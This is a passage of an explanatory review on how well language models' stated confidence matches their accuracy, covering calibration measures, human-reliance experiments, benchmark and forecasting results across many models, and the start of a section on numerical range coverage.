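# Overconfident estimates from language models and their effect on human reliance

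## What do confidence, calibration and appropriate reliance mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. People ask chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about medicine, law, history and code. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. A user can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. If these estimates were dependable, the user could act on the answers with high estimates and check the others. Many studies have found that the estimates are too high on average, especially on hard questions, and researchers call this overconfidence.

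How harmful an overconfident estimate is depends on the reader, who may know the subject better or worse than the model does. Two lines of research are therefore relevant. Machine-learning researchers compare the estimates with the truth, while psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers study how people use the advice. These fields use different terms, and even "confidence" has several meanings.

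### Asking a model for an estimate

Most studies ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares several wordings of the request. The simplest asked the model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. Others asked it to reason step by step first, to list its best few guesses with a probability for each, or to judge, in a new session, an answer it had written earlier.

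A model can also express confidence with a verbal label instead of a number. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, offered five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". They also tried a format without labels, in which the model could answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. With a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. If a model maximises its score, a pass therefore shows that it estimates its chance of being right at less than two-thirds.

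On multiple-choice questions, a model can divide its confidence among all the options to give a full distribution, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to do in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. When the answer is a quantity, researchers can ask for a range that should contain the true value with, say, 90% probability, or for a distribution over all possible values. The test of a set of ranges is coverage, the share of them that contain the true value. Michael and colleagues also fixed the width of the range and asked for the probability. Their models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age at death. US life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers could check each stated probability against a known one instead of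 a single outcome.

All of these estimates are elicited, and two formats may not measure the same quantity. Ghosh and colleagues tested the percentage, the labels and the answer-or-pass choice on five small Qwen2.5 models. Rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean that two formats ranked the answers identically. Even when models had stated a confidence of 90% or more, they passed 27% of the time if given the option. Larger models may well be more consistent. Still, findings about a model's confidence depend partly on the format of the question.

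### Stated confidence and token probability

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model reports in its output, as a number or in words. Token probability comes from inside the model. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each one given everything before it. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product over its *T* tokens:

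$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Because the product shrinks as an answer gets longer, researchers often take its *T*-th root before comparing answers.

This number measures how expected the wording is, not whether the claim is true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows." Each word fits the words around it, so the token probabilities can be high even though the sentence is false.

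An answer's token probability also depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and measured each answer's token probability after different prompts, keeping the answer and its stated confidence fixed. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence figure. The same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. A claim that token probabilities are better or worse calibrated than stated confidence therefore means little unless the reader knows what text came before the answer when the probabilities were measured.

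Agreement between repeated answers is another signal of confidence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put each question to GPT-5-mini 20 times and recorded both the average stated confidence and how far the 20 answers agreed. Readers also draw conclusions from a model's hedges and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. They add that users see only the generated text. The relevant signal for questions about human reliance is therefore the confidence cue, which is the number, label, wording or explanation from which a person infers how sure the AI is.

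### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with frequency, so that claims given 80% are right 80% of the time. The measures are easier to follow with numbers, so take an invented AI that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right: 54 of 60 on familiar topics (90%) and 16 of 40 on obscure ones (40%). Let *c* be the confidence shown for an answer, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy:

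$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A negative result means underconfidence. Since this is a difference of averages, figures that are too high on some questions and too low on others can cancel out. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. It sorts answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers in the bin:

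$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, but Kim and Kang found that the choice of context mattered much more. Changing the estimator shifted their comparison of stated and token confidence by 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the context shifted it by 0.287.

Neither formula asks whether the right answers got higher figures than the wrong ones. That property is discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets one would win, with a tie counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than a coin and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order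 of the figures matters to it. The Brier score, finally, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here are three displays that could accompany the invented AI's answers.

| Shown on familiar / obscure topics | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
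| 90% / 40% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.150 |
| 98% / 80% | 90.8% | 20.8 points | 0.208 | 0.79 | 0.218 |
| 70% / 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |

The flat 70% display is perfectly calibrated because exactly 70% of the answers are right, but it doesn't help a user identify which 30 answers to distrust. The inflated display of 98% and 80% is miscalibrated, but it still ranks the topics in the same order as the accurate display.

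The Brier score mixes the two properties, and a standard decomposition pulls them apart:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the calibration error, but with the gaps squared. Resolution is the weighted squared distance of each group's accuracy from the overall accuracy, and it is higher when the display better separates answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and the AI's accuracy, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The accurate display scores 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15. The inflated display has the same resolution, but its miscalibration raises its score by 0.068. The flat display has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so it scores 0.21.

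Real models can produce something close to the flat display. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement among repeated samples with verbal labels that they had converted to probabilities and calibrated. The labels had about half the calibration error (ECE 0.033 against 0.068) but also half the resolution, because they clustered near the models' average accuracy. Agreement had the better Brier score. Comparing ECE alone would favor the labels, even though they were less informative.

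Well-calibrated confidence can still discriminate too weakly between right and wrong answers for a user to filter out most errors without losing many right answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions, with well-calibrated confidence and an AUROC of 0.71, near the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 they found in published work on factual questions. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would discard 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still discard about 28%.

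### Reliance, and how experiments measure it

Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Some studies call them misuse and disuse. To observe either, experimenters need to know what the person would have done without the AI, so they usually have the person decide, see the AI's advice and its confidence, then decide again. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 use this design.

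Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a typical experiment. Participants looked at a photograph and decided whether it showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw the AI's choice and its confidence, shown as a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar, and gave a final answer. They practised on ten photographs, then judged 30 in the main task without feedback. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the participant's group. Li and colleagues called the 70% condition well calibrated. Its average confidence matched its accuracy, but that doesn't show how well the individual percentages distinguished right advice from wrong.

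Four outcomes are possible when a person's first decision differs from the advice and one of the two is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes them as follows, but calls the last one "incorrect self-reliance".

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's | Over-reliance |
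| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance |

When a person and the AI agree from the start, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. Ten of the 22 studies in the review still used a coarser count based on final answers. This count treats people as over-relying even if they made the same mistake as the AI before seeing any advice. Rates from studies with different counts are therefore not comparable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two other measures that don't take correctness into account. Switch fraction is how often people change their answer to the AI's. Weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. For example, someone who first guesses 50, sees the AI's answer of 100 and settles on 75 has given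 the advice a weight of 0.5.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They object to grading reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out right, because the person could not know that beforehand. They define the level of reliance as the probability of taking the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, and over-reliance as a level above the rational one. They divide the lost performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it about as often as one should but on the wrong questions. Discrimination here is the person's, whereas the AUROC above concerns the AI's figures. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly distinguishes outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded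 reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

### One user, three displays

Suppose the invented AI has a user who is right 60% of the time on both familiar and obscure topics. The user knows this, takes the display at face value, and adopts the AI's answer whenever the figure shown is above 60%. Real people are less consistent, but this simplification isolates the display's effect.

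When the display shows 90% for familiar topics and 40% for obscure ones, the user follows the AI on the familiar topics and gets 54 of 60 right, then keeps their own answers on the obscure ones and gets 24 of 40. The total is 78, better than the AI alone (70) or the user alone (60). When the display shows 98% and 80%, the user follows every answer and gets 70. The display still ranks the topics correctly, but both figures are now above the user's own 60% accuracy, so the user follows the AI on obscure topics too and gets 16 right instead of 24. When the display shows a flat 70%, the user again follows every answer and gets 70, even though that figure is calibrated. A user who learned how much the 98% and 80% figures were inflated could get back to 78, but no correction to a flat 70% would show which topics the AI is weak on.

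If we judge reliance by outcomes, even the user who gets 78 right over-relies, because that user adopts six wrong answers on familiar topics. Yet following the AI on those topics was the best policy available. By the strategy standard, the only user who over-relies is the one who sees the inflated display and follows the AI on everything, including obscure topics. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the eight lost answers are all reliance loss.

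The example also shows that the size of the overconfidence does not determine how much it reduces the user's total. Suppose the display reads 98% and 55%. It is overconfident by 10.8 points, but the user still follows the AI only on familiar topics and still gets 78, because the inflated 55% is below the user's own 60%. Figures that are too low can reduce the total more than inflated ones do. If the display reads 55% and 20%, it is underconfident by 29 points, the user never follows the AI, and the total falls to 60.

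## How often are models right when they say they are sure?

The view that language models overstate their certainty began with tests on models that are now old. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested five models, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight sets of questions covering subjects from arithmetic and dates to law and business ethics. Most of the confidence figures were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and the models gave high figures for wrong answers too. With the simplest prompt, average ECE was 0.52 for GPT-3, 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for GPT-4. The models' ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones improved less, with average AUROC rising from 0.51 for GPT-3, about the same as chance, to 0.63 for GPT-4.

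Calibration can improve even when a model gets no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On the grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, GPT-4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31 with the simple request. When Xiong and colleagues told it to reason step by step first, it got 93.6% of the problems right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. ECE fell to 0.064 because accuracy rose and confidence was already high. Since every answer had the same confidence, readers could not use it to identify the wrong ones.

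### Eleven models from 2024 and 2025

Michael and colleagues tested newer models and registered their analysis plan in advance. They compared five models that companies market as reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer, with six ordinary chat models. The newest were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a gap of nine percentage points towards overconfidence.

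That average combines six quite different tests. The table shows the mean across the eleven models for each test, calculated from Michael and colleagues' individual model results.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law-school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 points |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is correct | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |
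| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from the US college admission test | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |

Weighting the six sets equally gives a confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 73%. Weighting them by number of questions gives 81% and 72%. Neither result exactly matches the headline figures, but confidence exceeds accuracy by seven points in the first and nine in the second, so the claim of overconfidence on average holds for these questions.

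The HaluEval results should be interpreted separately because the models rated answers they were given instead of writing their own. Michael and colleagues showed each model an answer, told it the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false, so overconfidence on this set means accepting false answers. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most overconfident, with an average confidence of 95.7%.

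The logic puzzles show that a stated confidence may mean little unless the reader knows which model produced it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported an average confidence of 81% and got 42% of the puzzles right, while o3 reported 82% and got 97% right. Only 86 puzzles were left after the researchers removed those that at least one model had failed to answer in a usable form, but the difference in accuracy is too large to be noise. The study's main finding does not hold for o3, whose mean confidence was below its accuracy on five of the six sets, including by 22 points on the reading questions.

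### LifeEval: checking confidence against a known probability

The logic puzzles differ from the science questions in much more than difficulty, so the table cannot show that difficulty makes the models overconfident. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. As described in the previous section, a model guesses a person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a margin set by the test. A wider margin makes the question easier.

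The life tables behind the true probabilities list the chance *q* that a person of a given sex who reaches a given age will die at that age. For a person of sex *s* who has reached age *a*, the chance that a guess *k* is within *r* years is

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr)$$

Here *S* is the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *i*. For a woman of 80, a guess of 88 and a margin of one year, the formula adds her chances of dying at 87, 88 and 89. Her chance of dying at 87 is her chance of surviving from 80 to 87, multiplied by the chance that a woman of 87 dies before turning 88.

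Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, because nobody can know when a particular person will die. Reasoning models were right 54.2% of the time and chat models 52.8%. Both groups therefore guessed ages nearly as well as the tables allow, and the remaining differences between them are in their confidence figures.

On the same task, the models were overconfident or underconfident depending on the width of the margin. With a margin of one year, the narrowest of the four, their average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

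Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models, with an expected calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. They showed almost no overconfidence on average, stating 53.5% confidence and being right 54.2% of the time, while chat models stated 66.5% and were right 52.8% of the time. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Reasoning models also rounded less, with multiples of five making up 61% of their figures, compared with 91% for chat models.

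Some of this advantage may come from memory. The life tables are public, and a model that recalls them can calculate the answer. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check each written explanation for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. The two Claude reasoning models are more informative because they showed almost no strong evidence of recall. On the answers with no sign of recall, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.071, while the best chat model, GPT-4o, had 0.084. The advantage is smaller in this comparison, but it remains.

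The reasoning models' good calibration on LifeEval, an ECE of 0.037, also does not extend to every task. The same two Claude models had ECEs of 0.39 and 0.33 on the logic puzzles, where they got fewer than half of the answers right, so a user should not expect similar calibration on unrelated questions.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. The results that Michael and colleagues report for individual models closely follow this pattern, called the hard-easy effect. Eleven models and six question sets make 66 combinations. Models were underconfident in 20 of the 24 combinations where accuracy was above 90%, and overconfident in 25 of the 29 where it was below 60%.

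There is a long-running argument that the effect is partly a statistical artefact. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and any noisy signal moves less than the thing it tracks. Let *a* be a model's accuracy at some level of difficulty and *c* its mean confidence there, and suppose that the two have a straight-line relationship:

$$c = m + b\,(a - m)$$

The slope *b* measures how far confidence follows accuracy, and *m* is the one level of accuracy at which the model is calibrated. Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the overconfidence:

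$$c - a = (1 - b)(m - a)$$

If *b* is 1, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is zero everywhere. If *b* is below 1, the model is overconfident when its accuracy is below *m* and underconfident when it is above. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and *m* is 75%. On questions where the model is right half the time, it states 62.5%, which is 12.5 points too high. On questions where it is right 95% of the time, it states 85%, which is 10 points too low. A model whose confidence varies too little with difficulty can therefore look overconfident without any general tendency to exaggerate. Whether it looks overconfident overall depends on which questions the researcher picked.

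LifeEval gives a fairly direct estimate of 1 − *b*, because Michael and colleagues regressed each model's overconfidence on question difficulty, measured by how often the best possible guess would fail. The coefficient averaged 0.73 for chat models, so their confidence fell by only about three points when a question became ten points harder. For Claude Haiku 3 the coefficient was 0.996, so its confidence barely responded to difficulty. For reasoning models the average was 0.17. Reasoning models are therefore better calibrated on this test mostly because their confidence falls more as questions get harder, and lowering confidence equally on all questions would not have produced the same improvement.

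Noise doesn't explain everything. If the errors were noise with no upward bias, mean confidence would equal mean accuracy, and *m* would be close to the models' average success rate of about 53%. On a line through the LifeEval results for the narrowest and widest margins (34.2% stated against 9.6% true, and 80.5% against 92.0%), stated confidence equals accuracy at about 66%. This estimate is crude because it uses only two results, but it is consistent with the chat models' average excess of nearly 14 percentage points. Michael and colleagues suggest that unknown unknowns contribute to the bias. These are relevant facts that a model lacks without any sign that it lacks them. The section on causes covers other explanations.

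Someone who sees 34% beside a guess with a 10% chance of being right has bad information, whether the gap comes from bias or is an artefact of noise. But the artefact argument does undermine any general claim that models are overconfident by a certain number of points, because that number depends partly on the test.

### Newer models and more reasoning

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 more recent models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their benchmark has 200 questions with four options each. One of the researchers wrote them by hand and the team keeps them private, so that companies cannot train on them. A quarter are puzzles about objects moving in space, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are precise calculations, and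 another ask for particular words in well-known books. The rest are meant to be unknowable, for instance the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered the whole set three times.

The main measure is the Brier score. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875, a natural baseline. The table shows some of the results.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
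|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
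| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser, although all five got more than half of the questions right. Their confidence figures were inaccurate enough to outweigh their correct answers. Four of the five are older models. The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is a small model from a recent generation, and it scored worst of all by a wide margin. Nearly all of its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right.

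Most of these numbers are Brier scores or ECE values, which do not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues do report the direction for the two extremes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the book questions. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best-scoring models in the study, was underconfident in all four categories, although researchers usually warn about overconfidence.

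On the unknowable questions, the stronger models stated 25% confidence, as they should if they were guessing, but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues read this as harmless underconfidence. It could equally mean that the answer options hinted at the correct answers, which would make the questions easier than intended. The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 28% of them right. One volunteer is too few to show much about how models compare with people, and a lead of 0.002 in Brier score is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model.

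GPT-5 ran at three levels of reasoning effort, so its results help show what extra reasoning does. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort. Differences in ECE across the three settings were well within the variation between runs. The uncertainty term in the Brier score, which depends only on accuracy, accounts for about 0.009 of the 0.024 improvement between low and standard effort. Most of the rest probably reflects better separation of right answers from wrong ones. The gap on LifeEval was much larger, but it was between different models, which vary in many ways besides how long they reason.

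### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting is a harder test of confidence because the right figure is rarely close to 0% or 100%. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a perfect system would always solve a mathematics problem with full confidence, but that no amount of knowledge would remove all the randomness from a future event. Forecasts also have a practical advantage for researchers, because a model cannot have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training ended.

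A forecaster gives the probability that an event will happen, which may be far below 50%, so overconfidence here means giving probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%. Suppose events that a model puts at 90% happen 70% of the time, and events that it puts at 10% happen 30% of the time. If there are equally many of each, the average forecast and the share of events that happen are both 50%, so comparing these averages shows no error. Researchers therefore plot the observed frequency against the stated probability and look at both ends of the curve.

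Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models, the strongest of which were OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and concerned events in the second half of 2024. The main set had 334 questions and a second set had 130. For the second set, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened so that the articles could not reveal the outcome. Each model received summaries of relevant news articles and made five forecasts per question.

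The models were typically overconfident about events they rated as likely, and reasonably calibrated for events they put below 10%. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, gave near-certain probabilities to events that happened about half the time. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70% and much too confident above that, while o3 and o3-pro were closer to perfect calibration. The wording of the request could make models underconfident instead. When Lu asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after the fact, the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

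Lu's headline comparison is with ten expert forecasters whom Metaculus paid to answer some of the same questions. It gives the experts a Brier score of 0.0225 and o3 a score of 0.1352, but it appears to compare a median with a mean. The experts' 0.0225 is their median over questions. Their mean is 0.1573, which puts o3 slightly ahead on means, although the experts answered only 157 questions and so the sets differ too. In the second set, the experts' mean was 0.1222 on 41 questions, and o3-pro's was 0.1307 on all 130. These figures don't show whether experts or the best models forecast better. Lu's finding about calibration does not depend on this comparison.

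In a Carnegie Mellon University study, Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to predict how many items they would get right, then to estimate afterwards how many they had got right. The tasks were trivia, American football games, the Academy Awards and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own account of the study, reports that both the people and the chatbots predicted higher scores than they got. After the task, people lowered their estimates towards their real scores, while the chatbots' estimates tended to go up.

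Gemini's results on the sketches were the most extreme. It predicted that it would identify 10 of 20, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14. Claude Sonnet was less overconfident than the other models. The study was published in 2025 and used versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from the preceding two years. A model that badly misjudges its total score could still report higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

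Later models have not clearly become better forecasters. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, sampled 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and gave six models only the questions, without news or web search. On events from the second half of 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). A forecaster who ignored the questions and always gave the overall share of events that happened as the probability would have scored about 0.216, so the models did only slightly better.

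A constant forecast at the average rate has no resolution and no calibration error, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term of the decomposition. A model's lead over that forecast is therefore its resolution minus its calibration error, which was between 0.024 and 0.033 for the Claude models. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, the calibration error exceeded the resolution by 0.018, so a user would have done better to use the average rate. These differences don't show whether the probabilities were too extreme or too cautious. However, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nel that found leading models systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another betting site, and mostly worse than the average rate.

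Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.1 on the Polymarket questions, by 0.009, although it had scored far better on ConfidenceBench, with 0.103 against 0.191. Progress on puzzles and calculations evidently did not carry over to forecasts made without current information. This is more striking because a design flaw means the newer models' training data may have included some of the outcomes, which should have helped them. Li and colleagues treated events from 30 June 2025 onwards as new to every Claude model, but they list a training cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

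The most recent models appear in a study of football. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kick-off. The group included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. With web search and two hours to go, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did as well as the bookmakers' odds, with a Brier score of 0.497 against 0.498. (With three outcomes the score runs from 0 to 2, so it isn't comparable with the scores above.)

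Schröder and colleagues found no consistent bias in the probabilities, which deviated from the ideal line in some ranges but not always in the same direction. This is the best evidence against a universal tendency to overconfidence, but they tested calibration on the average of the seven models' probabilities, where one model's overconfidence can cancel out another's underconfidence. The averaging probably hid little, because the models' forecasts were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.94. The small number of matches is a bigger problem. If 50 outcomes each have a 60% chance, the share that occur will typically differ from 60% by about seven points through luck alone, so a modest bias could go unnoticed.

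Football may also be an unusually favourable subject. Bookmakers publish careful probabilities for every match, and the models mentioned odds or betting markets far more often in their explanations when they had web search. A model that finds the odds can repeat the bookmakers' calibrated figure, but few of the questions people ask a chatbot come with a published probability.

The models in this study also rated their general confidence in each forecast, separately from the match probabilities. Schröder and colleagues ranked these ratings within each model and compared the groups. The favoured outcome happened 49.8% of the time in the lowest group and 73.1% of the time in the highest. A reader could therefore use the ratings to judge which forecasts deserved more trust, although they are not calibrated probabilities.

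### Are models systematically overconfident?

The evidence is against systematic overconfidence, if that means that models of every kind usually claim too much. Confidence exceeded accuracy in 40 of the 66 combinations of model and question set that Michael and colleagues tested. This happened in 26 of 36 combinations for chat models and 14 of 30, slightly less than half, for reasoning models. In these studies, the newest model clearly shown to be overconfident is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the newest clearly shown to be underconfident is Claude Opus 4.6. The only result for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is the football one, which shows no consistent bias in either direction.

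When a model often gets a type of question wrong, its stated confidence is usually too high. This was true of GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023, of most of the 2025 models on logic puzzles, and of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 2026. On some tests, the best reasoning models are not overconfident, partly because fewer questions are hard for them.

Published averages probably overstate the problem for everyday use. Researchers prefer difficult questions because a test on which every model scores 98% cannot rank them, and those are the questions that produce overconfidence. Someone who mostly asks for well-known facts may see confidence estimates that are too low on average. Oppenheimer makes a similar point in Bittel's account, saying that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web and be both right and appropriately confident. None of these studies measured confidence on a representative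 sample of what people ask, so it is unknown whether models are overconfident or underconfident on average in ordinary use.

Users also can't correct the models' confidence figures by subtracting a fixed amount. In the study by Michael and colleagues, subtracting the headline nine points from the confidence stated in every answer would leave the models more than 16 points overconfident on the logic puzzles and make them 21 points underconfident on the reading questions, up from 12.

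## Do models' numerical ranges contain the true value as often as promised?

A single figure with a confidence percentage is not much use when estimating a quantity. A forecast that a new clinic will treat 4,000 patients in its first year is almost certainly wrong if it means exactly 4,000. A planner needs a range, such as 3,000 to 5,500, and some idea of how often ranges like it contain the true value, which is called coverage. Unlike LifeEval, most studies of ranges fix the probability, let the model choose the width, and then measure coverage.

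### FermiEval and its 99% ranges

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a test called FermiEval from 1,000 questions set for the Science Olympiad, a school competition. The questions ask for the order of magnitude of a quantity, such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. The answer key gives the exponent, so 6 means about a million. They tested small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok). They asked each model for two whole numbers, *L* and *U*, so that the range from 10<sup>*L*</sup> to 10<sup>*U*</sup> would contain the answer with a requested probability.

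When models were asked for ranges with a 99% chance of containing the answer, the ranges contained it only about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the request was for 90%, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Requesting 99% instead of 90% should have cut its misses to a tenth, but the number of misses stayed about the same.

Coverage alone is a poor target, because a model could reach 100% by always answering "between zero and infinity". Epstein and colleagues therefore also used the Winkler score, which penalises both width and misses:

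$$W = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\, d$$

Here α is the permitted miss rate, which is 0.01 for a 99% range, and *d* is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the range contains it. Lower scores are better. If the true exponent is 9, a 99% range of 5 to 7 scores 2 + 200 × 2 = 402. A 99% range of 2 to 12 is five times as wide but scores only 10, because it contains the true value.

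The multiplier 2/α rewards honest ranges. Raising the upper end by a small step always adds one step of width to the score, but it subtracts 2/α steps whenever the truth lies above the range. These changes balance on average when the chance of the truth lying above the range is α/2. The same holds at the lower end, so a model minimises its expected score by leaving half of the permitted miss rate on each side.

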